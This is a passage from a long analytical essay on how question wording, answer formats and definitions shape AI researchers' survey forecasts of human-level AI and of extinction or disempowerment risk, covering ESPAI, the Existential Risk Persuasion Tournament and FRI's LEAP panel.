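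A different part of the survey offers a rough check on which of the two forecasts to trust more. Respondents said how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. Grace and colleagues extended those rates in a straight line and found that the median area would reach human level in 19 years, which is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 years for FAOL. Most respondents also said that progress had sped up, which would make even 19 years too long. But the median area is a poor guide to the slowest one, and both HLMI and FAOL require the slowest area to reach human level. The result therefore fits a loose reading of "every task" at least as well as a literal one.

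### Other definitions under similar names

The name HLMI is older than ESPAI. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, introduced it for a survey they ran in 2012 and 2013. They wanted a term without the associations of "artificial general intelligence" or "human-level", which they thought would put some respondents off. Their HLMI could do "most human professions" at least as well as a typical human. That is a much lower bar than ESPAI's, which requires machines to do everything better and more cheaply than human workers. They later had doubts about the word "most", since it could mean most of the professions that exist or the professions in which most people work. One expert wrote to them objecting that nobody could say what a typical human was.

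Müller and Bostrom invited 549 people to estimate when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, and 170 replied. The median date for a 50% chance was 2040, less than 30 years away at the time. Like ESPAI's HLMI question, theirs assumed that science would continue without major disruption, and no questions about particular jobs came first. So asking about professions doesn't by itself push forecasts into the next century. The comparison with FAOL is loose, however, because the question covered most professions rather than all occupations, and the respondents were unusual in that 72 of the 170 had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence or its risks. The 29 respondents from a list of the most-cited AI authors gave a median of 2050.

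The survey also let respondents tick "never", an option ESPAI lacks. Only 4% ticked it for the date by which HLMI would be 50% likely, but 16.5% did for the 90% date. The published medians exclude these answers, so they reflect only respondents who expected HLMI to become that likely at some point.

A more recent definition is closer to FAOL but doesn't require machines to do every job. In February 2026, the organizers of a meeting of AI safety leaders asked attendees about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they defined as AI able to fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. As in ESPAI, machines had to be able to do the work better and more cheaply than people, and only feasibility counted. Among the 59 attendees who agreed to have their answers published, the median year for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033.

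That is 83 years before ESPAI's date for FAOL, but the wording doesn't explain the whole gap. The people at the meeting worked on risks from AI, and many would not have chosen that work if they had thought advanced AI was a century away. They also answered more than two years later, after much progress in AI. The 90% threshold could still matter a lot, because it excludes the jobs that are hardest to automate, which determine the date of FAOL. Including physical work seems to have mattered less. Several attendees said it had made their dates later, and one estimated the difference at one to three years.

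These two definitions differ widely but are easy to confuse because both are called HLMI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* gives ESPAI's definition correctly in its summary, and correctly credits the "most human professions" version to Müller and Bostrom in its chapter on definitions. But its chapter on forecasting methods attaches Müller and Bostrom's wording to ESPAI's result, presenting the 69-year gap as the difference between asking about FAOL and asking about machines that can do most professions as well as a typical human. Language models drafted most of the review, and the error remained after researchers checked the text against the sources.

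The substitution changes the meaning of the result. Matching a typical person in most professions is easier than outdoing human workers in all of them, so a later date for FAOL would seem sensible to a reader of that chapter. But the 2023 survey asked about every task and every occupation, with the same standard of performance, and respondents gave a later date for automating every occupation, which should come no later than automating every task.

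## Extinction, severe disempowerment and loss of control

The answers to ESPAI's questions about catastrophe contradict each other, much as the answers about tasks and occupations do. In 2023, one group of researchers gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance that AI will cause human extinction or severe disempowerment. Another group gave a median estimate of 10% for the chance that humanity's inability to control AI will cause the same outcome. One cause can't be more likely to bring about an outcome than all causes together, so something besides the researchers' views of the danger must have affected their answers.

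### The four questions

Nearly every respondent answers two questions that mention extinction. In the earlier one, respondents assume that HLMI "will at some point exist" and divide 100% among five kinds of long-run effect on humanity: extremely good (such as a rapid increase in human flourishing), mostly good, roughly neutral, "on balance bad" and "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

Near the end of the survey, the software picks one of three further questions at random. The basic question asks how much probability respondents give to "future AI advances" causing either human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The loss-of-control question replaces "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The 100-year question adds "within the next 100 years" to the basic one.

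Grace and colleagues and AI Impacts report these results for 2023:

| Question | People | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five outcomes ("extremely bad") | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Basic | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Loss of control | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| 100-year limit | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The paper's abstract describes the last column as people who gave "at least" a 10% chance, and an appendix chart is labelled "10% or higher", but the main text uses "greater than 10%" for the three later questions. If 51% of the loss-of-control group had answered more than 10%, the median would be above 10%, but it was exactly 10%. The shares therefore include everyone who answered 10%, a popular round number, and it would be wrong to report that half of the group put the risk above 10%.

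The question with a 100-year limit got a lower mean than the basic question and a smaller share of answers at 10% or more, as logic requires. Chance would produce a gap in the shares that large in only one or two of every hundred random splits. The gap in the means is less certain. Taken at face value, the 100-year mean is almost nine tenths of the basic one, which suggests that respondents expect an AI catastrophe, if it happens, to probably happen within a century.

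### Why one cause scored higher than all causes

The basic question covers any human extinction caused by AI advances, whether because people lose control of AI or because, for example, a government or terrorist group uses it to build weapons. The loss-of-control group should therefore have given a median of 5% or less. The 2022 survey had produced the same two medians, 5% for the basic question and 10% for loss of control, from about 150 people each.

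The doubling from 5% to 10% comes mostly from the median jumping between round numbers. A group's median reaches 10% once half its members answer 10% or more, which 47% of the basic group and 51% of the other group did. If about 40 of the 1,321 people in the basic group had answered 10% instead of 5%, their median would also have doubled, but their mean would have risen by only 0.15 percentage points. Chance alone would produce a four-point gap between groups of this size about one time in fifteen.

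Rounding doesn't explain the difference in means, however. The loss-of-control mean was 3.2 points higher, and fewer than one in a hundred random splits would produce a gap that large by chance. The loss-of-control mean was also higher in 2022, at 20.5% against 15.7%. Much of the difference lies among the more worried respondents. About a quarter of the basic group gave 20% or more, while about a quarter of the loss-of-control group gave 30% or more. The wording effect is probably real, but it raised the mean by about a fifth, much less than the doubled median suggests.

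Naming a cause can raise an estimate because respondents don't have to think of one themselves. A person who reads "future AI advances" has to imagine how AI could end human power, and may write a small number if nothing comes to mind. The phrase about control gives them one way it could happen. In an experiment from the early 1980s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some people how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than a thousand people, and asked others how likely it was that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood. People gave the earthquake version higher probabilities, although it describes only one way the flood could happen.

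The question's grammar may also explain the gap. Researchers asked about the chance of "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing extinction may take the inability for granted and estimate only whether it would lead to extinction. Suppose a researcher gives a 40% chance that people lose control of AI and a 25% chance that this would end in extinction or severe disempowerment. The intended answer is 40% of 25%, or 10%. If she also gives 2% to other causes, her answer to the basic question is 12%. But if she takes the loss of control for granted, she can consistently answer 25%. If everyone held these views, about a third of the group misreading the question this way would be enough to produce the three-point gap.

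Both explanations would be stronger if researchers think loss of control is the main danger. The correct answers to the two questions would then be almost equal, so a small effect could reverse their order. The survey did not ask which cause respondents had in mind when they answered the basic question.

Splitting the question in two would help separate the explanations. One random group would answer the loss-of-control question unchanged. Another would first estimate the chance that people lose control of AI, and then the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment if they do. Multiplying each person's two answers gives the probability the loss-of-control question was meant to measure. If the products average less than the basic group's 16%, misreading is the likelier explanation, since both the single and split versions name the cause.

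The anomaly also affects an argument that AI Impacts makes from the three questions together. AI Impacts concludes that the median researcher puts the overall risk at 5% or more, because a 5% risk from one cause, or within one century, implies at least a 5% risk from all causes and for all time. That implication is correct, but respondents didn't answer consistently with it, so a high answer to the narrower question doesn't guarantee a high answer to the broader one. The conclusion doesn't depend on this step, because the median answer to the basic question was already 5%.

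### How five outcomes shape one answer

The five-outcome question and the basic question have the same median, but the mean for "extremely bad" outcomes is 9%, compared with 16.2% for the basic question. Mostly the same people answered both, so a difference between groups can't explain the gap. The meaning of the questions can't explain it either, because "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" covers at least as much as extinction, and the instruction to assume HLMI should push the answer up. For example, someone might think that HLMI has an 80% chance of ever existing, that it would bring a 10% risk of extinction, and that weaker AI brings none. That person should answer 10% to the five-outcome question and 8% to the basic one.

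A likelier cause is the rule that the answers must add up to 100%. A very worried researcher can write 60% in a single blank without thinking about anything else, but with five boxes has to consider how much to leave for the other four, including those for good outcomes. People who are unsure also tend to start from an even split and adjust it, a habit psychologists call partition dependence. Starting from 20% in each of five boxes raises the answer of someone who would otherwise have written 1% and lowers the answer of someone who would have written 60%. The second change is larger in percentage points, so the mean can fall while the median stays the same.

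The answers look compressed toward an even split of 20% per box. The averages for the five boxes, from best to worst, were 23%, 29%, 21%, 18% and 9%, so the first four were all fairly near 20%. Only one in ten respondents gave 25% or more to the worst box, "extremely bad" outcomes. If the survey had given extinction and permanent disempowerment a box each, the two together would probably have received more than 9%.

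The "on balance bad" option may also have drawn some answers away from "extremely bad". A researcher who expects people to live comfortably under machines that make all the important decisions might count this as severe disempowerment if asked directly, but would perhaps choose the milder label here. Because the medians are similar, Grace and colleagues suggest that most people who imagined an extremely bad outcome had extinction or comparable disempowerment in mind. The difference between the means makes this less certain.

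Answers to the five-outcome question also changed more between 2022 and 2023 than answers to the other two. Its mean for extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents giving 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%. The basic question's mean rose slightly, from 15.7% to 16.2%, and the loss-of-control mean fell slightly, from 20.5% to 19.4%. Someone who saw only the five-outcome results would conclude that researchers had become less worried. AI Impacts changed the order and flow of the questions between the two editions, which may have affected one question more than the others, but the published results don't show whether it did.

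### Why extinction cannot be subtracted out

None of the four questions is about literal extinction alone. A researcher who answers 5% may assign all of it to extinction, or 0.1% to extinction and 4.9% to a future in which people survive without any power over their lives. Comparing answers across the four versions can't show how she divided the 5%, because every version counts both outcomes. If she is consistent, her answer gives only an upper limit on her probability of extinction.

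If a new version of the basic question left out the words about disempowerment, subtracting its mean answer from the original's would give the average probability of disempowerment without extinction. Subtracting medians would not reliably do so. Suppose three researchers put the combined outcome at 5%, 5% and 20%, and extinction alone at 0%, 5% and 10%. Both medians are 5%, so their difference is zero, even though two of the three researchers give some probability to disempowerment without extinction. The means are 10% and 5%, and their difference of 5 points is the correct average.

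In the AI Impacts FAQ, Katja Grace explains that the team chose the broad wording to include scenarios that are effectively the end of humanity, even if some people are still alive. She accepts that this leaves unclear how much of the estimated risk is literal extinction, but says there is some evidence that the share is low. Some respondents mentioned other risks in their written comments, and in her experience AI researchers often worry more about problems other than extinction. She also accepts that calling the result a "risk of extinction" can mislead, especially if that phrase makes people think of different causes than "disempowerment" does.

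A government that wants to prevent both outcomes can use the combined number. But the distinction matters to anyone who reports the result or has to choose precautions, since those against an engineered plague differ from those against a gradual handover of decisions to machines.

### The critics of the survey

When the 2023 results came out, news outlets ran headlines saying that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected objections from several researchers whom AI Impacts had invited. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He argued that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI threatens human existence. He also objected that respondents had to assume in some questions that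 HLMI would be built, which not every researcher expects, and that almost any answer to those questions could support an alarming conclusion.

Of the four risk questions, only the one with five outcomes includes the assumption about HLMI, and that question had the lowest mean and the smallest share of answers at 10% or more. The assumption may have raised the answers, but other features of the question evidently lowered them more.

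Dietterich's broader point is harder to test because all four questions mention extinction. A respondent who thinks the idea is absurd can write 0%, but might write 1% or 2% because they feel the surveyors must have a reason to ask. The public survey data allow a partial check. According to AI Impacts, half of the respondents answered questions about everyday risks such as misinformation before they were asked about extinction, and the other half did not. If this context influences people's answers, the two groups' extinction estimates should differ.

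The machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven took part in the survey and later regretted it. He told Scientific American that it encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying a mechanism, what the AI could do, or when. Without those details, two people who answer 5% may be thinking of different events. The vagueness didn't necessarily raise the estimates, though. The average rose when the survey named a broad cause, and a more detailed scenario could have raised it further by making the danger easier to imagine, or lowered it by revealing an implausible step.

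Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected to who was surveyed. The survey did not invite authors from two conferences on AI and ethics, and she suspected that senior researchers were less likely to answer an email from strangers. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were indeed only 69% as likely to take part as researchers in general, but their answers were hardly different. Grace and colleagues found that 59% of them gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents. The share was lower, at 48%, among people with 20 or more years in their field. It is unknown how authors from the ethics conferences would have answered.

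Grace replied in the same article that it is important to find out whether most AI researchers consider the danger to human existence a concern, though not to the exclusion of everything else. That defends asking the question, but Dietterich also questions the value of the answers, because he doubts that most respondents analyze the risk carefully before they write a number. They probably don't, given that the whole survey takes about 16 minutes. Respondents who said they had thought a lot about the subject gave a median of 9% on the extinction questions, compared with 5% for those who said they had thought about it little. More thought may lead people to higher estimates, or worried people may think about the subject more.

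### A question about extinction alone

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting exercise held in 2022, did ask about literal extinction. Participants estimated how likely AI was to cause humanity to go extinct by 2100. Grace and colleagues give the medians, with 95% intervals that show how far chance could have moved them:

| Group | Median | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49% to 10% |
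| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1% to 4.03% |
| General existential risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9% to 14% |
| Superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) | 0.38% | 0.10% to 0.75% |

The nearest ESPAI question is the one with the 100-year limit, which had a median of 5%. The data can't show that extinction accounts for three of those five percentage points and disempowerment for the other two. The tournament had so few AI experts (the AI, nuclear and biological experts together numbered 59) that the interval for their answer includes 5% as well as numbers far below 3%. The tournament's deadline was 78 years away, while ESPAI's was 100. The two also drew on different kinds of people. The tournament's participants had agreed to take part in a forecasting tournament, whereas ESPAI paid a broad sample of published authors for 15 minutes of their time.

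Differences between groups of respondents can be much larger than the gap that the wording would have to explain. In the tournament, the superforecasters' median was one eighth of the AI experts' median on the same question. Only a split ballot could isolate the effect of the words "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

### How other surveys have used the wording

ESPAI's basic question has become standard in other surveys, usually with changes. For the Harvard audience survey of March 2026, Greg Kestin and Nate Soares kept the question and added an instruction: "Assume that companies developing AI technology proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention." Respondents therefore estimate the risk in a world without effective regulation, rather than the overall risk. Someone who sees a 40% risk in that world, and an even chance that governments will step in and cut it to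 10%, should answer 25% to ESPAI's question and 40% to the Harvard one.

The survey also replaced the blank with seven ranges: under 5%, 5–20%, 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80%, 80–95% and above 95%. Only two lie below 20%, although about three quarters of ESPAI's basic group had answered 20% or less. The middle range, 40–60%, was labelled "roughly a coin flip" and is a natural choice for people who don't know. The median answer before the event fell in that range. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* uses the midpoint of each range to calculate a mean, so a person who would have written 5% counts as 12.5% after choosing "5–20%".

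None of this can explain the change during the evening, because the same 89 people answered the same question twice, with the same ranges and added instruction. Their median rose to the 60–80% range after a talk by Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 chose a higher range. The paper acknowledges that social pressure may have played a part.

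In November 2026, Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers the same question, word for word, that 1,321 researchers had answered. The models' median estimate was 10%. The middle 90% of their estimates ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers. The agreement among models is weak evidence about the risk itself, because their estimates probably reflect published human opinion. When the models explained their estimates, 18% of the explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources.

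Kauk varied how much the models reasoned before answering, but not the wording of the question, so the study can't show whether the models' estimates depend on wording. The text around the question differed from ESPAI's. The prompt asked for a number between 0 and 1, a range around it, and the most likely cause from a list of four. The list described loss of control as "the inherent difficulty in controlling agents far more intelligent than humans", and 88% of the answers named loss of control as the main cause.

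Every model received the question and the list of four causes in one message, so it had processed the causes before it gave an estimate. ESPAI's basic question names no causes. If naming a cause raises models' estimates, as it seems to raise researchers', part of the 10% could be due to the list. The study's 3,330 calls cost about $35, so running a version without the list to test this would cost about the same, and running the loss-of-control question would cost another $35.

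### How the wording gets lost

People who cite ESPAI often drop part of the question. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that researchers estimated "a mean 14.4% extinction risk within 100 years". The number and the time limit are right, but this wording leaves out disempowerment, and the mean alone doesn't show that half of the group answered 5% or less. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports the five-outcome question more carefully. It gives the 38% share, quotes the words "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)", and includes the condition that AI able to outperform people at all tasks is developed.

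Short labels such as "p(doom)" and "x-risk" make it easy to lose track of which outcome is meant. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, explains "p(doom)" as a person's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe. Some people use it to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. "X-risk", short for existential risk, also varies in meaning. The mathematician Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, uses it for the risk that AI kills everyone, while Kauk's title uses "existential risk" for ESPAI's combination of extinction and disempowerment. The same person could answer 5% under the narrower definition and give a much higher number under the broader one.

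In September 2026, three Anthropic researchers publicly described the risk from AI in different terms. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned, wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, agreed that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. Samuel Marks, who leads its work on overseeing advanced AI, wrote that "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)" could happen in the next few years. Only Hubinger gave a probability, and only Marks included outcomes other than extinction, as ESPAI does.

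Hubinger's number is a much stronger claim than the same answer to ESPAI's basic question, because Hubinger excludes disempowerment and allows only ten years. On the basic question, 47% of respondents gave 10% or more. Anyone who agrees with Hubinger should also give more than 10% there, but someone who answers 12% might put only 3% on extinction and less than 1% on extinction by 2036. The survey therefore can't show how many researchers share Hubinger's view, even if they all answered consistently.

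Press coverage then grouped the estimate with others. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) accurately restates it as a chance of human extinction within a decade, then says Geoffrey Hinton, Elon Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, have echoed Hubinger's position for years. Hinton's 10–20% is also for extinction, but the article mentions no deadline for it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* quotes Amodei's estimate of 10–25% for something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which need not kill everyone. The three estimates overlap numerically but differ in outcome or time frame. Hinton told CNN in August that anyone who offers such a probability is just giving a gut feeling.

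## Percentages or odds for very small risks

If an estimate of extinction risk is a gut feeling, as Hinton suggests, people have to turn it into a number, and the survey's scale can affect which number they give. ESPAI asks for percentages. When a different group switched from percentages to odds, after seeing examples of rare events, their median estimate of the risk of human extinction fell by a factor of 750,000.

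### The lightning experiment

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022 and surveyed 912 college graduates alongside it. The graduates came largely from the UK and the US, according to Bridget Williams, who wrote about the results with FRI.

The graduates first answered in percentages. Their median estimates of the chance of human extinction by 2100 were 5% from any cause and 2% from AI. For extinction from any cause, the graduates' median fell between those of the tournament's experts (6%) and superforecasters (1%). In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the institute's research director recalls wondering whether they could have just asked random people on the internet.

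FRI then went back to the same group with a follow-up survey. It began with ten events of known probability, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning at some point in one's life (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The graduates then filled in the X in a "1-in-X" chance of each risk. The institute's 2023 report on the tournament gives these medians:

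| Extinction by 2100 | As a percentage | As 1 in X, after examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

An answer of 5%, or 1 in 20, is 750,000 times as large as 1 in 15 million. An answer of 2%, or 1 in 50, is 600,000 times as large as 1 in 30 million. Both ratios are a little under six orders of magnitude, or a factor of a million.

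The experiment asked about both extinction from AI and extinction from any cause, but later accounts differ on which it covered. The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* correctly applies the factor of 750,000 to extinction from any cause. Some summaries compare the 5% for extinction from any cause with the 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI, which doubles the ratio to 1.5 million.

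The two answers about AI have very different implications for policy. With eight billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction amounts to 160 million expected deaths, while a 1 in 30 million chance amounts to about 270.

The ratio between the answers to the two questions changed little, however. The median for AI was two fifths of the median for all causes when the graduates answered in percentages, and half of it when they answered in odds. A ratio of medians is only a rough guide, but the graduates seem to have kept their sense of how AI compares with other dangers, even though their answers to both questions were far lower in odds.

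### The format and the examples changed together

The follow-up survey changed the answer format and added the examples at the same time, so the drop can't be attributed to either alone. It also wasn't a split-ballot experiment. The graduates had already answered once, and someone who sees a list of rare events and then gets the same question again may conclude that their first answer was too high. One advantage over ESPAI's design is that the same group gave both sets of answers.

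Some evidence suggests that the examples affected people's answers. The new medians, 1 in 15 million and 1 in 30 million, are slightly lower than the odds of a newborn becoming president. FRI later repeated the exercise without the rarest examples, and Karger told Rodriguez that several people chose the lowest number still on the list. They may have had no idea how small that number was, or they may have meant that the risk is as low as a risk can be.

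The answer format may also have mattered, perhaps because examples lower the answers only when tiny numbers are easy to write. Comparing four randomly assigned groups would be enough to test this: percentages without examples, percentages with examples (with lightning listed as 0.0003%), odds without examples, and odds with examples. A fifth group could answer in odds after seeing a list that stops at 1 in 100, to show how closely answers follow the list.

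The experiment would also show how much of the drop is a framing effect. Since 5% and 1 in 20 are the same number, changing the format alone should not change the answers. But examples add information, so a person who learns how rare death by lightning is may have a good reason to revise an estimate. The two answers then don't contradict each other in the way that the answers about tasks and occupations do. The drop is a problem for anyone who relies on the percentages, whether or not it is called framing. An FRI researcher, replying to the forum post, made a related distinction and called the result a measurement problem with low probabilities rather than framing, which he takes to be mainly about how a question is phrased.

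### Why small risks are hard to write as percentages

Written as a percentage, 1 in 30 million is 0.0000033%, and few people ever write such a number. The percentages people see in polls and weather forecasts are mostly between 1 and 99, and a respondent who sticks to whole numbers can choose only 0% or 1% for a risk below 2%. Going from 1% to 0.0001% also feels like a small change, because it is less than one percentage point. In odds, the same change is from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million, and the four extra zeros make it easier to see that the risk is 10,000 times smaller.

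*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) suggests that for risks below 1%, where percentages need decimals, expected frequencies (in the form "5 out of every 100 people") may work better. But it advises against comparing risks in the "1 in X" form, because readers may think 1 in 700 is a bigger risk than 1 in 500. A respondent who made that mistake in the FRI survey would have written a larger X to express a larger danger. The coin at the top of the scale should have prevented some of these errors, but probably not all.

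Research has not settled whether people reason better about risks with frequencies or with probabilities. *Managing Expert Disagreement for the Policy Process and Beyond* (2022) describes almost three decades of debate on the question and describes the best format, if there is one, as unclear. *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014) cites a study of weather forecasts in which people understood probabilities better than frequencies, contrary to earlier work. These studies are an imperfect guide to surveys, because understanding someone else's estimate is a different task from producing one.

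Avital Morris, writing with FRI, explains that people usually treat a very small probability as zero, but give it too much weight once someone asks them to think about it. If so, merely asking about extinction raises people's estimates. Switching to odds wouldn't remove that bias, although it could make the bias harder to notice by producing much smaller estimates.

### Does the 5% median survive?

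If AI researchers answer as the graduates did, ESPAI's median of 5% could stand for something like one in a million. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace gives several reasons to doubt this.

She argues that someone whose guess is 0.0001%, and who feels obliged to enter a whole number, would enter 0 or 1 rather than 5. That is convincing for people who have a number in mind, but many respondents may start from a phrase such as "very unlikely" and then look for a number to match. On a scale from 0 to 100, that number could well be 5. Karger gives the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who was asked on a podcast about the chance of AI causing human extinction. By Karger's account, Khan said she was an optimist and leaned toward lower risk, and then put it at maybe 15%.

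The medians alone don't prove that the graduates are a counterexample to Grace's argument, although they look like one. Suppose five graduates first answered 0, 1, 5, 10 and 20%, and later answered, in the same order, 1 in a billion, 1 in 100 million, 1 in 15 million, 1 in 10 and 1 in 5. The median falls by a factor of 750,000, yet only the middle person's answer changed by more than rounding can explain. Testing the argument would require comparing each person's two answers and counting how many went from 5% or more to one in millions.

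Grace also asks whether 10% means less than 2% if 5% really means less than 1%, and what 50% would then mean. On the basic extinction question, 47% of the researchers answered 10% or more. Assuming they meant what they answered, the median could fall to one in a million only if more than nine in ten of the others had meant something that small. Even if everyone who answered below 10% had meant zero, the mean would still be at least about 11%, down from 16.2%.

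This makes a complete collapse of the ESPAI median unlikely. Grace adds that it would be strange for the true distribution to have many answers above 10% and few around 5%. But it would not be so strange if researchers fall into two camps, one seriously worried and one that considers the idea barely possible. The FAOL forecasts are split in much the same way.

Her last argument is that people who think about AI risk for long enough should come across other rare events, so if examples of such events reliably lowered estimates, the most thoughtful respondents would give the lowest numbers. They actually give similar or somewhat higher ones, though perhaps only because worried people think about the subject more. Researchers can also read about AI for years without comparing its risk to that of a rare event such as a lightning strike.

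The tournament offers a better test of reflection, since it followed the same people over time. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither specialists nor superforecasters materially moved the other side in four months of discussion. The AI experts' median for extinction caused by AI by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, far less than a 600,000-fold drop, and Karger warns against putting much weight even on that change. Months of argument with people who gave far lower numbers didn't turn the experts' percentages into one in millions, which supports Grace, although nobody had asked them to answer in odds.

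So the effect is probably much weaker among AI researchers than among the graduates, but it could still matter a great deal. If odds and examples lowered the researchers' median of 5% by a factor of 600, a thousandth of the effect on the graduates' AI estimate, it would become 1 in 12,000. A factor of ten would lower it to 0.5%, close to superforecasters' estimates of the risk of extinction from AI.

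### Whether anyone has repeated it

Grace knew of only one observation of the effect when she wrote the FAQ. The follow-up with fewer examples is a partial repeat, but it came from the same institute and drew on the same survey. In September 2024 Karger said FRI had not yet tried the method on superforecasters or experts and might do so later. The FRI researcher who replied to the forum post in late 2025 said that the institute's newer panel of AI experts included tests of framing and that the results would follow.

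ESPAI would be a good place to run the missing experiment. If the 1,321 people who got the basic extinction question in 2023 had been split among the four combinations of format and examples, each version would have had about 330 answers. That is too few to detect a difference of a few percentage points, but more than enough to detect a tenfold drop.

### Why a lower answer need not be a better one

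Even if researchers gave much lower numbers when asked for odds, those numbers wouldn't necessarily be more accurate. In a small demonstration on a podcast, Karger asked Rodriguez for the odds that a given person in the US would die from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million, then changed her answer to 1 in 70,000 after hearing the figure for lightning. According to Karger, the right answer is around 1 in 50,000, so her first guess was at least 20 times too low and the example improved it. This was only one person, and Karger says it isn't known whether examples help on average. Early results from a larger FRI experiment suggest that some ways of asking about rare events do produce more accurate forecasts than others.

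Unlike deaths from stings, human extinction has no track record to check estimates against, but the graduates' other answers allow a rough test of consistency. Williams reports that their median prediction for the year of human extinction was 2500. If the risk were the same every year, an even chance of extinction by 2500 would mean a chance of about 11% by 2100. That is fairly near the 5% they gave as a percentage, and more than a million times the 1 in 15 million they gave in odds. The odds answer would fit the 2500 prediction only if almost all of the risk came after 2100.

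The year they gave is not very reliable, because the same graduates predicted that only nine billion more people would ever be born. At the current rate of roughly 130 million births a year, that number will be reached in about 70 years, some four centuries before the extinction date they gave. Many of them were apparently guessing, whatever the format.

The odds answer also requires more confidence than most people could justify. Someone might be almost sure that AI can't cause extinction, but allow one chance in a thousand that the worried experts are right and the risk is 1%. That chance alone adds 1 in 100,000 to the person's estimate, which is 300 times the graduates' answer of 1 in 30 million. Giving the graduates' answer requires near certainty both that extinction is unlikely and that the people who think otherwise are wrong. This doesn't show that 2% or 5% is right, since a person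 with these views should still answer far below 1%.

Forecasting records can't show which number is more accurate either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no correlation between accuracy on the tournament's short-run questions and beliefs about existential risk. FRI hopes to learn more from simulated worlds in which the true probabilities are known. Morris notes that until such tests succeed, some advocates of precaution would treat a forecast of 0.000001% for a catastrophe as if it were 0.001%, on the grounds that forecasters may be unable to tell the two apart.

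## Asking for the best-matching scenario and reporting a probability

FRI launched the newer panel with the promised framing tests, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in June 2025. For one question in its first survey, experts predicted how the panel would vote at the end of 2030. FRI published their answers as the chance that AI would progress slowly or rapidly. Critics pointed out that these are different quantities, and FRI corrected its report in December 2025.

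### The panel and its question

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that 339 experts completed at least one of the panel's first three surveys. Of these, 119 work on AI policy, 76 are computer scientists, 76 work in the AI industry and 68 are economists. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public. Experts earn up to $2,000 a year for taking part and can win prizes for accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey of five or six questions, so rushed answers are less of a worry than in ESPAI.

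The scenario question read "At the end of 2030, what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" slow, moderate or rapid progress "as best matching the general level of AI progress?" Long descriptions of the three scenarios followed. In brief:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of AI | Capable assistant | Effective collaborator | Surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks |
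| Freelance software jobs | Half of those that take a person a day | Almost all that take up to five days | All, better than any human freelancer |
| Research | Good literature reviews | Rapid advances in fields such as solar cells | Years of work done in months or days |
| Household robots | Load a dishwasher slowly in some homes | Do the dishes as fast as people | Help in any home in the world |

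Respondents were to consider what AI could do, whether or not anyone used it that way. A task counted only if AI could do it about as cheaply and reliably as a human professional.

On average, the experts answered 28% for slow progress and 23% for rapid progress, which leaves 49% for moderate progress. The median answer for rapid progress was 20%, and the middle half of answers ran from 10% to 30%.

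In the first version of their report, Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the world "most closely mirroring" the rapid scenario, but they dropped that wording for the 28%, which they described as the chance that progress would plateau near current levels. *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's forum post announcing the panel, also originally left out the closest-match wording and gave a 23% chance of a rapid scenario.

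### What an answer of 28% could mean

A reader who sees "28%" next to "slow progress" could take it as the chance that the slow scenario comes true, the chance that it fits better than the other two, or the share of panelists who will choose it. One person can hold a single set of beliefs and have a different number for each. Suppose a respondent sees four possible worlds at the end of 2030 and guesses how the panel would vote in each:

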